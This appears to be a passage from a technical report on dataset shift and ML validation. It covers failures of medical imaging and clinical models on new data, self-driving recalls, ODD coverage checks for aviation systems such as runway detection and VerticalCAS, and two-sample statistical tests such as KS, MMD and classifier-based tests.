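Each network trained on X-rays from a single hospital did significantly worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The NIH network's 95% confidence interval in Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is too wide to show that its performance did not drop.

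The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, far above its score at either hospital alone. The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If $a$ is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, $b$ is the same share for the other X-rays, and ties count half, then

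$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$$

In the full collections, $a$ is 0.915 and $b$ is 0.201, so the AUC is 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this trivial model on the combined test set. A network can easily learn to use the hospital in the same way, since a network they trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital.

They confirmed the mechanism with a controlled experiment. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varying how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on the combined test set but not in Indiana. Only the link between hospital and diagnosis had changed,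 so that link explains the misleading gain.

The experiment doesn't explain every drop in the table. Curators labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand, while two different language-processing programs extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from written reports. Some of the difference between hospitals may therefore come from differences in what counted as pneumonia.

A model can also perform worse on new data from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that recognises COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the data set used to develop it and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The two collection periods overlapped, although the second ran eleven months longer.

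### Clinical models in 2025 and 2026

Changes in hospital routine can matter as much as a change of hospital. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts death within two weeks. They first looked for data shifts by comparing the distributions of the model's outputs, which doesn't require knowing which patients had died. They then used the recorded deaths to measure the harm from those shifts.

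One of the hospitals began ordering fewer tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. After these changes, the AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The BNP change also lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, and the D-dimer change lowered it by 0.16 for those with digestive disease. Ordering fewer tests changes the inputs and can also change what a missing result implies about a patient. Some of these patient groups are small, and the published error margins reflect only random variation in training, so the individual figures are less certain than those margins suggest.

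The researchers detected no shift when two Toronto hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive one. They also detected no shift over the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, though using a 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals lost 0.05 in AUC for patients aged 65 or older at academic ones.

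A model can lose calibration on new data and still rank cases well. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine treatment. At a second centre, its AUC was still close to 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. Doctors there could have used it to decide whom to examine first, but a rule such as "treat above 20% risk" would have selected too many patients.

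*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025) tested a model of antibiotic-resistant infections on patients from 2024, a later year than its training data. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened from 0.088 in cross-validation to 0.326 on the 2024 patients. Predicting 50% for everyone would have scored 0.25. Recalibration lowered the score to 0.207, still more than twice the cross-validation score. The paper attributes the worse performance partly to new antibiotic policies and strains, but the developers had only 210 training cases, and a model fitted to so few can do badly on new patients even when the patient population hasn't changed.

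*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six studies and found lower performance on external data in all of them, though the size of the drop varied widely. A prostate scan classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. A network that Harper and colleagues tested on older trauma patients still caught 86% of positive cases (its sensitivity), but its specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%. The false alarm rate among patients without the condition therefore rose fivefold, from 6% to 30%, and measuring only sensitivity would have missed this.

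### Recalls and investigations of road vehicles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. Its runtime monitor should detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the regulator found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne obscurants (which would include fog and dust), or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes.

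These findings concern the cameras and the monitor. NHTSA doesn't state that Tesla's training data lacked images with glare, and more such images might not have helped, because a camera blinded by the sun may not capture the car ahead at all. The agency has not yet established a defect. It moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026 and was still asking Tesla for data in July (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

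Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has recalled its software over several unusual road situations. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix touched a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, and a second car touched the same truck a few minutes later. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo writes that the software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion" of the truck and calls such an encounter exceptionally rare. The report does not mention training data, and its entry for the cause is "not reported", so it does not establish whether the truck was an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The cause is also "not reported" in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which concerns collisions with chains and gates.

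A car can also recognise an unusual scene and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Since the car detected the water well enough to slow down, at least part of the fault lay in how the system responded. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) of its 3,791 vehicles, using maps and weather-related controls to exclude times and places where fast roads might flood.

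Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven drove between cones into closed freeway lanes around San Francisco on one day in May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving other freeway hazards too much priority, or to both. New data could improve recognition, but correcting the priorities might require a change in the planning software. Waymo updated both by the end of June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because taxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

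In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers only software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. School buses had not changed that August, which suggests that the failure came from a change in the software rather than in the environment.

None of these documents compares the error rate in the named condition with the rate in ordinary driving. A controlled test can make that comparison by changing only the images. Guérin and colleagues ran such a test on brightness, so the change in the images must have caused the fall in accuracy. But their results for small photographs don't show how much accuracy a car would lose in low sun.

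### Where performance carried over

Some models do as well on new data as on old. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), a systematic review, lists a brain scan model that was 96.4% accurate on its own data and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in Jammu. Another model, which uses electrical recordings of the brain, scored 99.7% on its own data and 99.9% on recordings from Iowa. These results are encouraging, but success on one other data set doesn't rule out that a model relies on a shortcut that works on both. Two more studies in the review used an independent data set but didn't report a separate score for it, so the published scores may give too favourable a picture.

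Among sepsis models, Sepsis Watch performed strongly across several health systems. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), which reports this, calls such results uncommon.

The model that scores best on the original test data may still be the best on new data, even when scores fall. The three networks of Zech and colleagues had AUCs of 0.931, 0.802 and 0.750 on test data from their own hospitals, and they ranked in the same order on data from Indiana. But the gap between the best and worst shrank from 0.181 to 0.090, and with so few pneumonia cases the order could be due to chance.

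A model's lead on its original data can disappear on new data, as happened with two Parkinson's models that analyse speech. The first model's AUC fell from 0.98 on its own data to 0.78 on other speakers, while the second's fell from 0.89 to between 0.77 and 0.82. The two models faced different external tests, but a developer who had chosen between them by their original scores would have gained little or nothing.

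### Which changes did most harm

The drops in performance are hard to rank because the studies use different measures and several things usually changed at once. In the medical cases, however, changes in how people produced or labelled the data tended to do more harm than changes in who the patients were. The Toronto model's performance fell far more in some patient groups when a hospital ordered fewer blood tests than it did for older patients in the move from community to academic hospitals. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical systems after deployment and also found that the decline in calibration tracked missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which inputs were available more closely than it tracked patient demographics or the frequency of the outcome.

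The Parkinson's review fits this pattern too. One brain scan model kept an AUC of 0.957 on images from a different scanner. A model based on handwriting and movement fell from a balanced accuracy of about 82% to between 38% and 65% when developers tested it on a language they had left out of training, where guessing between patients and healthy people would give 50%. Harper and colleagues' older trauma patients are the main exception, though the reviewers mention scan quality as well as anatomy as a possible cause.

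Calibration usually worsened before ranking did. In the systems studied in *Validation is not enough*, predicted risks drifted substantially while the AUC stayed acceptable for long periods. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would not have noticed that its alarm thresholds gradually came to correspond to different levels of actual risk.

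## Checking that the data cover the operating conditions

Importance weights can correct a test score when a condition is too rare in the test data, but not when the condition is missing. To find missing conditions, engineers turn the operational design domain (ODD) into measurable parameters and count how much data they have for each combination of values.

### Turning declared conditions into parameters

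Developers have to define "a normal approach" and "good weather" before they can count the images that show a normal approach in good weather. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write an operational design domain (ODD) as a table in which each row includes or excludes a range of some attribute. The table for their example, an experimental system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions, has 37 rows. These allow, for example, altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and vertical rates of up to 5,000 feet per minute, and exclude adverse weather. If an attribute has no row, the developers are assuming that it doesn't affect the system, and they need to check that assumption.

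A learned component needs a second table, because its inputs differ from the conditions around the system. For example, a network that advises a pilot to climb or descend uses the difference in altitude between two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. Werner and colleagues calculate the range of this difference from the highest vertical rate and the longest warning time. The component's table also records how the values of each parameter should be distributed and which sensor measures it. Some conditions, such as the weather in camera images, have no sensor of their own. Developers have to record the weather when they collect the images so that they can later count how many show fog.

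The conversion is harder when the input is an image. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) do it for the Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD) data set, which later supplied the images for Dario and colleagues' runway detector. Cappi and colleagues start with a landing cone defined by six parameters.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
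| Distance along the track to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway's heading | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

At three nautical miles, an aircraft inside the cone is between about 213 and 369 metres above the runway and at most 389 metres to either side of its centreline.

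Two matrices convert these ranges into limits on the runway's size and position in the image. One gives the positions of the runway's corners relative to the camera, and the other projects the corners onto pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide is about 16 pixels across from three nautical miles away and about 97 pixels across from half a nautical mile. A yaw of 10° moves it about 350 pixels sideways.

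Geometry doesn't determine what else is in the picture, so Cappi and colleagues ask experts to sort the visible features into four lists by their importance to a human observer. The runway's four-sided outline and main markings are essential. A control tower or a taxiway may help, while the colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. The fourth list contains features that rule out a runway, such as the cars and traffic signs on a highway. These lists help developers decide what to vary. If the colour of the fields shouldn't matter, the data need to include runways among fields of many colours.

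Limits of the data can also change the declared operating conditions. Cappi and colleagues restricted the operational design domain (ODD) to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which generated the images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Narrowing the ODD is a legitimate way to handle missing data if something keeps the system from operating outside the narrower limits. A later version of the image generator also uses Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can produce other weather and lighting.

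Conditions that look independent can also conflict. The ODD allows an aircraft to be 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from the aiming point, but it also requires the whole runway to be visible. The aiming point is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, so an aircraft that close has already passed the start, and a forward-facing camera can't capture the whole runway. The visibility requirement therefore rules out the nearest part of the cone.

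### Auditing the runway images

The image generator stores the aircraft's position and attitude with every synthetic image, so an auditor only has to compare six numbers with six ranges. Dario and colleagues found 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or about 64%, inside the cone. The generator doesn't store weather or lighting, so the share of images that meet every declared condition may be lower.

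Cappi and colleagues had plotted the aircraft positions for the training images and found that they spanned the whole cone. Both findings can be true, because data can reach every part of the cone and also extend well beyond it. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two similar measures from automated vehicle testing. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded data cover, and the second is how much of the recorded data fall within the declared categories. The 64% is a measure of the second kind, so it doesn't show whether any part of the cone lacks images.

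Images from outside the ODD aren't necessarily harmful in training. Werner and colleagues note that a broader range of training data can make a model perform better and more consistently. In a test set, however, such images distort the score by adding successes and errors from conditions in which the component isn't meant to operate.

The cone also leaves out differences between airports. The runway detector's final training set had 6,410 images of only 22 runways. More images of those runways would fill the cone more densely without adding new markings, surfaces or surroundings. Cappi and colleagues note that thousands of images per runway resemble one another and encourage overfitting, while a few dozen can miss extreme positions.

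*LARD 2.0* (2026) addresses some of these problems. It narrows the cone, divides it into segments and covers hundreds of airports with more than one runway. It also labels runways as inside the ODD or an extended version of it, so users no longer have to work this out.

### Completeness and representativeness

Data are complete if they contain examples from every relevant part of the operational design domain (ODD), and representative if those examples appear in the expected proportions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to demonstrate both.

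A data set can have the right proportions and still be incomplete, because random selection favours no condition over another but easily misses rare ones. Suppose one landing in 5,000 takes place in a particular kind of ground fog. If developers pick 1,000 landings at random, the probability that none of them has this fog is about 82%.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, give an example of nearly complete data with the wrong proportions. They examined simulated encounters between two aircraft whose altitudes differed by up to 2,800 feet in either direction. They divided this range into 100 equal intervals, or bins, and found data in about 90% of them. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the distribution they had set as a target was much broader. They measured the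 mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of data that should fall in bin $i$ and $Q_i$ is the share that does. The divergence is zero when all the shares match, and it grows quickly when data are scarce in bins where the target requires them. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the researchers gave each empty bin a share of one in a million. They count a divergence of 0.5 or more as a failure. The altitude difference failed, with a divergence of 1.04. The time until the aircraft are closest had data in every bin and a divergence of 0.0002.

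The failure may be due more to the target than to the data. The researchers used expert judgement to choose a normal distribution, and they acknowledge that real encounters tend to have small altitude differences. Their own procedure is to base the target on real-world data if possible, then on simulations, then on physical assumptions, and on expert judgement only when none of these is available. The same data might pass against a target drawn from air traffic records.

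They also used a second measure, Cramér's V, which is based on the chi-squared test. The test itself was useless here. With close to two million rows of data it detects tiny deviations, and it rejected even the time parameter. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size:

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / n}$$

The altitude difference scored 0.17, which the researchers rate as good and which seems to contradict the other measure. The score seems to be this low because of a further division by the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 bins), which isn't in the formula. The researchers mention this division in their discussion, and the published values fit better with it than without it. Without the division, the score would be about 1.7, above the paper's failure limit of 0.4, and both measures would show that the proportions are wrong.

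Cappi and colleagues had no target distribution for their runway images, so they assumed that the test set represented the ODD and compared the training set with it. The runways had similar positions and sizes in both sets, but few images showed the runway as large as it looks shortly before touchdown. Such a comparison can't reveal a condition missing from both sets, and most of the images in each came from the same generator.

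For a test set, completeness is the more urgent of the two properties, because importance weights can correct wrong proportions.

### Counting combinations of conditions

Data can cover every parameter separately and still lack important combinations. A test set with foggy days and clear nights covers both fog and darkness but has no foggy nights. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a method they developed for finding such gaps. They tried it on VerticalCAS, an experimental collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The table lists the system's inputs.

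| Input | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

In the first step of the method, engineers merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, if this doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety. VerticalCAS has only five inputs, so Stefani and colleagues skipped this step.

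Engineers next analyze the dependencies between parameters. Where physical laws link parameters, they can prove that certain combinations are impossible or harmless. If a link is only statistical, they may be able to show that a combination is rare, but a strict completeness check must still include it unless the certification authority agrees to leave it out.

The engineers then turn the dependencies into constraints. Two aircraft can collide only if their altitude difference can shrink to almost nothing in the time left. Stefani and colleagues treat 100 feet as a near collision and assume that the other aircraft flies level, so the gap closes by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters is

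$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau)$$

Ten seconds before the closest approach, the limit is about 633 feet. At about 26 seconds or more before it, the whole 1,500-foot range matters. A second constraint removes combinations in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

In the binning step, engineers divide each parameter into intervals, which should be narrower where small changes affect safety more. Stefani and colleagues used equal widths for simplicity: 30 feet of altitude difference (a little less than the height of an Airbus A320), 200 feet per minute and one second. A bin in the combined space is one interval from each parameter. The coverage ratio is the share of relevant bins that contain at least one data point:

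$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{relevant bins with data}}{\text{all relevant bins}}$$

The data are complete only if this ratio is 1.

The full table has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 bins. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of simulation data, which would cover only 3.6% of the bins even if every row fell in a different one. Reducing the other aircraft's vertical rate and the previous advice to one bin each left 192,000 bins. The constraints removed 60% of those, leaving 76,416, or about 26 rows per bin.

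Coverage was still very low after the constraints were applied, with data in only 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant bins (2.62%). Before that, 6,455 of 192,000 bins (3.36%) contained data, so the constraints removed more than two thirds of the covered bins. The simulations were not designed for coverage, and successive rows from one encounter resemble each other, so a large number of rows is poor evidence of variety. The method's most useful product is the list of 74,415 empty bins, because engineers can turn each one into a new simulated encounter.

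Most of the reduction came from ignoring the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical rate, which shrank the space by a factor of 288. The constraints based on physical limits shrank it by a factor of 2.5. Stefani and colleagues justify the simplification by saying they were testing the geometry of encounters and that the other aircraft always flew level in their simulations. But the previous advice is an input to VerticalCAS. Even with full coverage of the reduced space, the tests could miss an error that occurs only after a particular piece of advice, or only when the other aircraft is climbing.

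The second constraint is also weaker than the first. Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. The altitude limit supports this for level-flying intruders, because it is based on the fastest possible approach, whatever the system advises. But the claim may not hold for aircraft that are moving apart. If one is descending away from another and VerticalCAS wrongly tells its pilot to climb, the two could end up on a collision course, and tests that leave out these situations can't reveal the error.

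Filling the empty bins would change the proportions of the data. In their work on representativeness, Stefani and colleagues check the proportions first, then the combinations, and repeat both checks whenever they add data. For a test set, engineers could instead fill every bin and then weight the results by how often they expect each combination to occur in operation.

### Why a covered bin can still hide a fault

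One data point is enough to cover a bin, but a network can be right at that point and wrong elsewhere in the same bin. Suppose the network errs in 1% of a bin. A single test at a random point has a 99% chance of missing the error. Engineers would need 299 random tests per bin for a 95% chance of finding it, or about 22.8 million tests for all 76,416 bins. Smaller bins would leave less room for hidden errors, but engineers would have more bins to fill.

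Stefani and colleagues compare the problem to an older model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a bin corresponds only to running the code. It doesn't require checking the output, so a data set could cover every bin while the network gave the wrong advice in all of them.

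Covering the inputs evenly doesn't guarantee even coverage of the network's internal features. Two encounters in the same bin may produce very different features, and two in distant bins may produce nearly the same ones. Coverage checks also miss parameters that nobody listed. For example, the runway images could fill every bin of the landing cone and still come from only 22 runways.

The earlier *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by EASA and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, proposed a stricter standard than one point per bin. It proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project demonstrated this only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by looking at a plot. It also didn't specify how finely to divide the ODD, and whether the data pass can depend on that choice.

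### Subspace counts, convex hulls and density estimates

For the landing cone, the coverage ratio depends heavily on the size of the subspaces. With three bins for each of the cone's six parameters, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and the 7,868 images inside the cone average almost 11 per combination. With five bins each, there are 15,625 combinations, and the images could cover at most about half of them. With ten, there are a million, and the images could cover at most 0.8%. A coverage ratio therefore means little without the number of bins and the declared ranges.

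Engineers can reduce the number of combinations the data must cover by requiring only that each pair of values from different parameters occurs together in at least one image. Six parameters with ten bins each give 15 pairs of parameters with 100 combinations per pair, or 1,500 in total, and each image covers 15 of them. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies this kind of testing, called combinatorial testing, to image data, using a model of the environment to build test sets with guaranteed coverage and to find missing data. A test set that covers every pair can still miss an error that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a long distance, a steep roll and a large yaw.

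A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data points. It gives a clear outer boundary but ignores how the points are spread inside. In the space of the six parameters, the landing cone is a box with 2⁶ = 64 corners. One image at each corner would produce a hull that covers the whole cone, even with no image of an ordinary approach near the middle. Stefani and colleagues add that hulls scale poorly to many parameters. Drawing a sphere around each data point accounts for gaps, but the coverage figure depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%.

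A density estimate places a smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps together, so low values show where data are scarce. Stefani and colleagues review work by Hirschle and colleagues in which density estimation scaled better than the other geometric measures and could locate thinly covered regions. But wide bumps can hide a small gap, and the estimate doesn't give a finite list of cases to cover.

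Subspace counts are the best choice when there are few parameters and engineers can justify the bin sizes, because they produce a list of specific gaps. Density estimates are more useful for deciding where to collect data when there are too many parameters to count every combination. A convex hull can only show that the data don't reach some outer part of the ODD.

### What the MLEAP project tried

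All these methods need parameters, but engineers often have only images or recordings. From 2022 to 2024, Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis tested what developers could do in practice in a project called MLEAP. The project's final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the views of these three organisations, not necessarily those of EASA. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, drew on more than 80 references, and tried the most promising methods on small data sets before moving to three aviation tasks.

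The three tasks were to reproduce the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, with a neural network; to find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft; and to transcribe air traffic controllers' speech despite background noise and different accents. The methods included ready-made software tools, measures of entropy (how varied the data are), principal component analysis (reducing many variables to a few), and neuron coverage (how much of a network the data activate).

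The methods produced useful results for the collision avoidance tables and the inspection images, but not for speech, where the project analysed embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent a recording). Most of the methods were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and none could isolate even a few of the factors that influence these properties. The report concludes that the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need careful expert analysis, and that no single tool is enough.

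Developers can still measure coverage as an exact ratio with the DLR method if they have clear parameters and a chosen bin size. Deciding which parameters and bins matter is harder, particularly for images and speech. For this, MLEAP recommends using the ODD to guide data collection before training, and then using the trained model's behaviour to adjust the data set. For example, if a runway detector fails mostly on wet concrete, its developers can add the runway surface to their parameters and measure coverage again.

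## Comparing two data sets statistically

Engineers need a list of parameters to count which conditions the data cover, and for images or speech they often don't have one. They can still compare two data sets directly, for example 1,000 test images with 1,000 images from trial flights. A two-sample test checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, and it doesn't require labels.

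*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the general procedure for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. Engineers choose a significance level $\alpha$, usually 5%, and calculate a test statistic, a number that grows with the difference between the samples. They then find the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the two distributions were identical. If the p-value is below $\alpha$, they conclude that the distributions differ. The probability of a false alarm when the distributions are identical is at most $\alpha$. The test's power is the probability that it detects a difference when there is one.

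A high p-value doesn't prove that two data sets match, because the test may have had too little power to detect a difference. Engineers checking conformance want evidence that the data sets match, so they need to state the smallest difference the test would probably have detected.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for one feature

For a single feature, such as an image's average brightness, engineers can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance:

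$$Z = \sup_z \left| F_p(z) - F_q(z) \right|$$

Here $F_p(z)$ is the share of values in the first sample that are at most $z$, and $F_q(z)$ is the same share for the second. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares across all values of $z$.

Suppose five test images have a brightness of 42, 55, 61, 68 and 74 on a scale of 0 to 100, and five images from a trial flight have 30, 38, 47, 52 and 66. The fractions of images at or below a given brightness differ most at 52, where they are 0.8 for the flight images and 0.2 for the test images, so $Z = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. This is weak evidence that the distributions differ, because two samples of five from the same distribution differ by at least 0.6 in 36% of cases. For larger samples of $n$ images each, the 5% significance threshold is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.27 for 50 images and 0.061 for 1,000.

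Engineers usually have more than one feature to test. If they test 20 independent features at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this probability to at most 5% by dividing $\alpha$ by the number of tests, so each of the 20 p-values must be below 0.25%. It works whether or not the features are independent, but it is stricter than necessary when they are closely related.

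The correction for multiple tests raises the threshold slowly as the number of features grows. With 1,000 images in each set, the threshold for the KS distance is 0.061 for one feature, 0.082 for 20 and 0.108 for 3,072, the number of colour values in an image of 32 × 32 pixels. Repeating the tests every day in operation increases the number of tests and requires a separate correction.

### Maximum mean discrepancy for many features

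Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half the test images show clear days and half show foggy nights, while in operation half show foggy days and half show clear nights. Fog appears in half the images of each set, and so does darkness. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is therefore zero for both features, although the two sets have no combination of weather and time of day in common.

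The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features together. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is

$$\kappa(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2/\sigma}$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. For samples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

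The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) equivalently defines the MMD as the largest difference between the two sets in the average value of any function from a certain class of smooth functions.

In the example, let fog and darkness each be 0 or 1, and let $\sigma = 1$. Two random test images show the same condition half the time, with a similarity of 1. Otherwise they differ in both features and have a similarity of $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. The average is 0.568, and it is the same within the operational set. An image from one set always differs from an image in the other in exactly one feature, so the similarity between the sets is $e^{-1}$, or 0.368. For large samples,

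$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx 0.568 + 0.568 - 2 \times 0.368 = 0.400$$

If both sets had the same mix of conditions, the result would be about zero.

The number 0.400 has no meaning on its own, because another kernel would give another value. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) therefore compares kernels by the power of the tests they produce. To get a p-value, engineers pool both samples, then repeatedly shuffle the labels that mark which set each input came from and recalculate the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original one. One example in that paper uses 70 points per sample and 2,000 shuffles.

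Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but successive images from one landing are not. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues faced this problem with mammograms, which come in exams of four images. They shuffled whole exams because shuffling single images would have produced too many false alarms. Engineers with runway images should shuffle whole landings for the same reason.

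MMD also takes a lot of computation. It compares every pair of images, so two sets of 1,000 images require about two million comparisons, and a hundred times as many images require ten thousand times as many. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a test that avoids the shuffling and runs hundreds of times faster, but loses about a factor of √2 in power.

### A classifier that tells the sets apart

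A classifier two-sample test replaces the fixed kernel with a trained model. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's version, engineters label inputs from one set 0 and inputs from the other 1. They shuffle the inputs, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the remaining $n$ inputs. If the distributions are identical, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$.

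With 1,000 held-out images, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and an accuracy of 55% has a p-value below 0.001. With 100 held-out images it is 5 points, and 55% is not significant. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give the approximate power for a classifier whose true accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n} - \tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 - \varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

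Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% gives the test a power of 94% with 1,000 held-out images and 26% with 100.

Engineers have to divide the data between training and testing the classifier. Using more images for training can make the classifier more accurate, but leaves fewer for measuring its accuracy. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small data sets for this reason, and adds that accuracy is a coarse statistic, which reduces the test's power.

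A classifier trained to tell two data sets apart also helps to explain how they differ. Engineers can look at the images that it assigned to one set with the most confidence, and its accuracy is easy to interpret. Zech and colleagues in effect ran such a test when they trained a network to recognise the hospital from a chest X-ray, and the network told the two collections apart almost perfectly.

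### Reducing images to features

Both KS tests and kernel tests work poorly on raw pixels. A single pixel carries little information about the content of an image, and moving the runway slightly sideways changes many pixels although the scene is nearly the same. Kernel tests also lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Engineers therefore convert each image to a shorter list of features and compare the features.

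Converting the data to features discards information, so some differences disappear. If brightness is the only feature, a set of foggy images and a set of equally bright snowy ones look the same. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) acknowledge that it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the features unchanged, but they expect such shifts to be very rare unless somebody causes them deliberately.

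### The "Failing Loudly" experiments

Their study was an early systematic comparison of feature types and statistical tests on images. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered only the test images and checked whether a statistical test could distinguish them from unaltered validation images.

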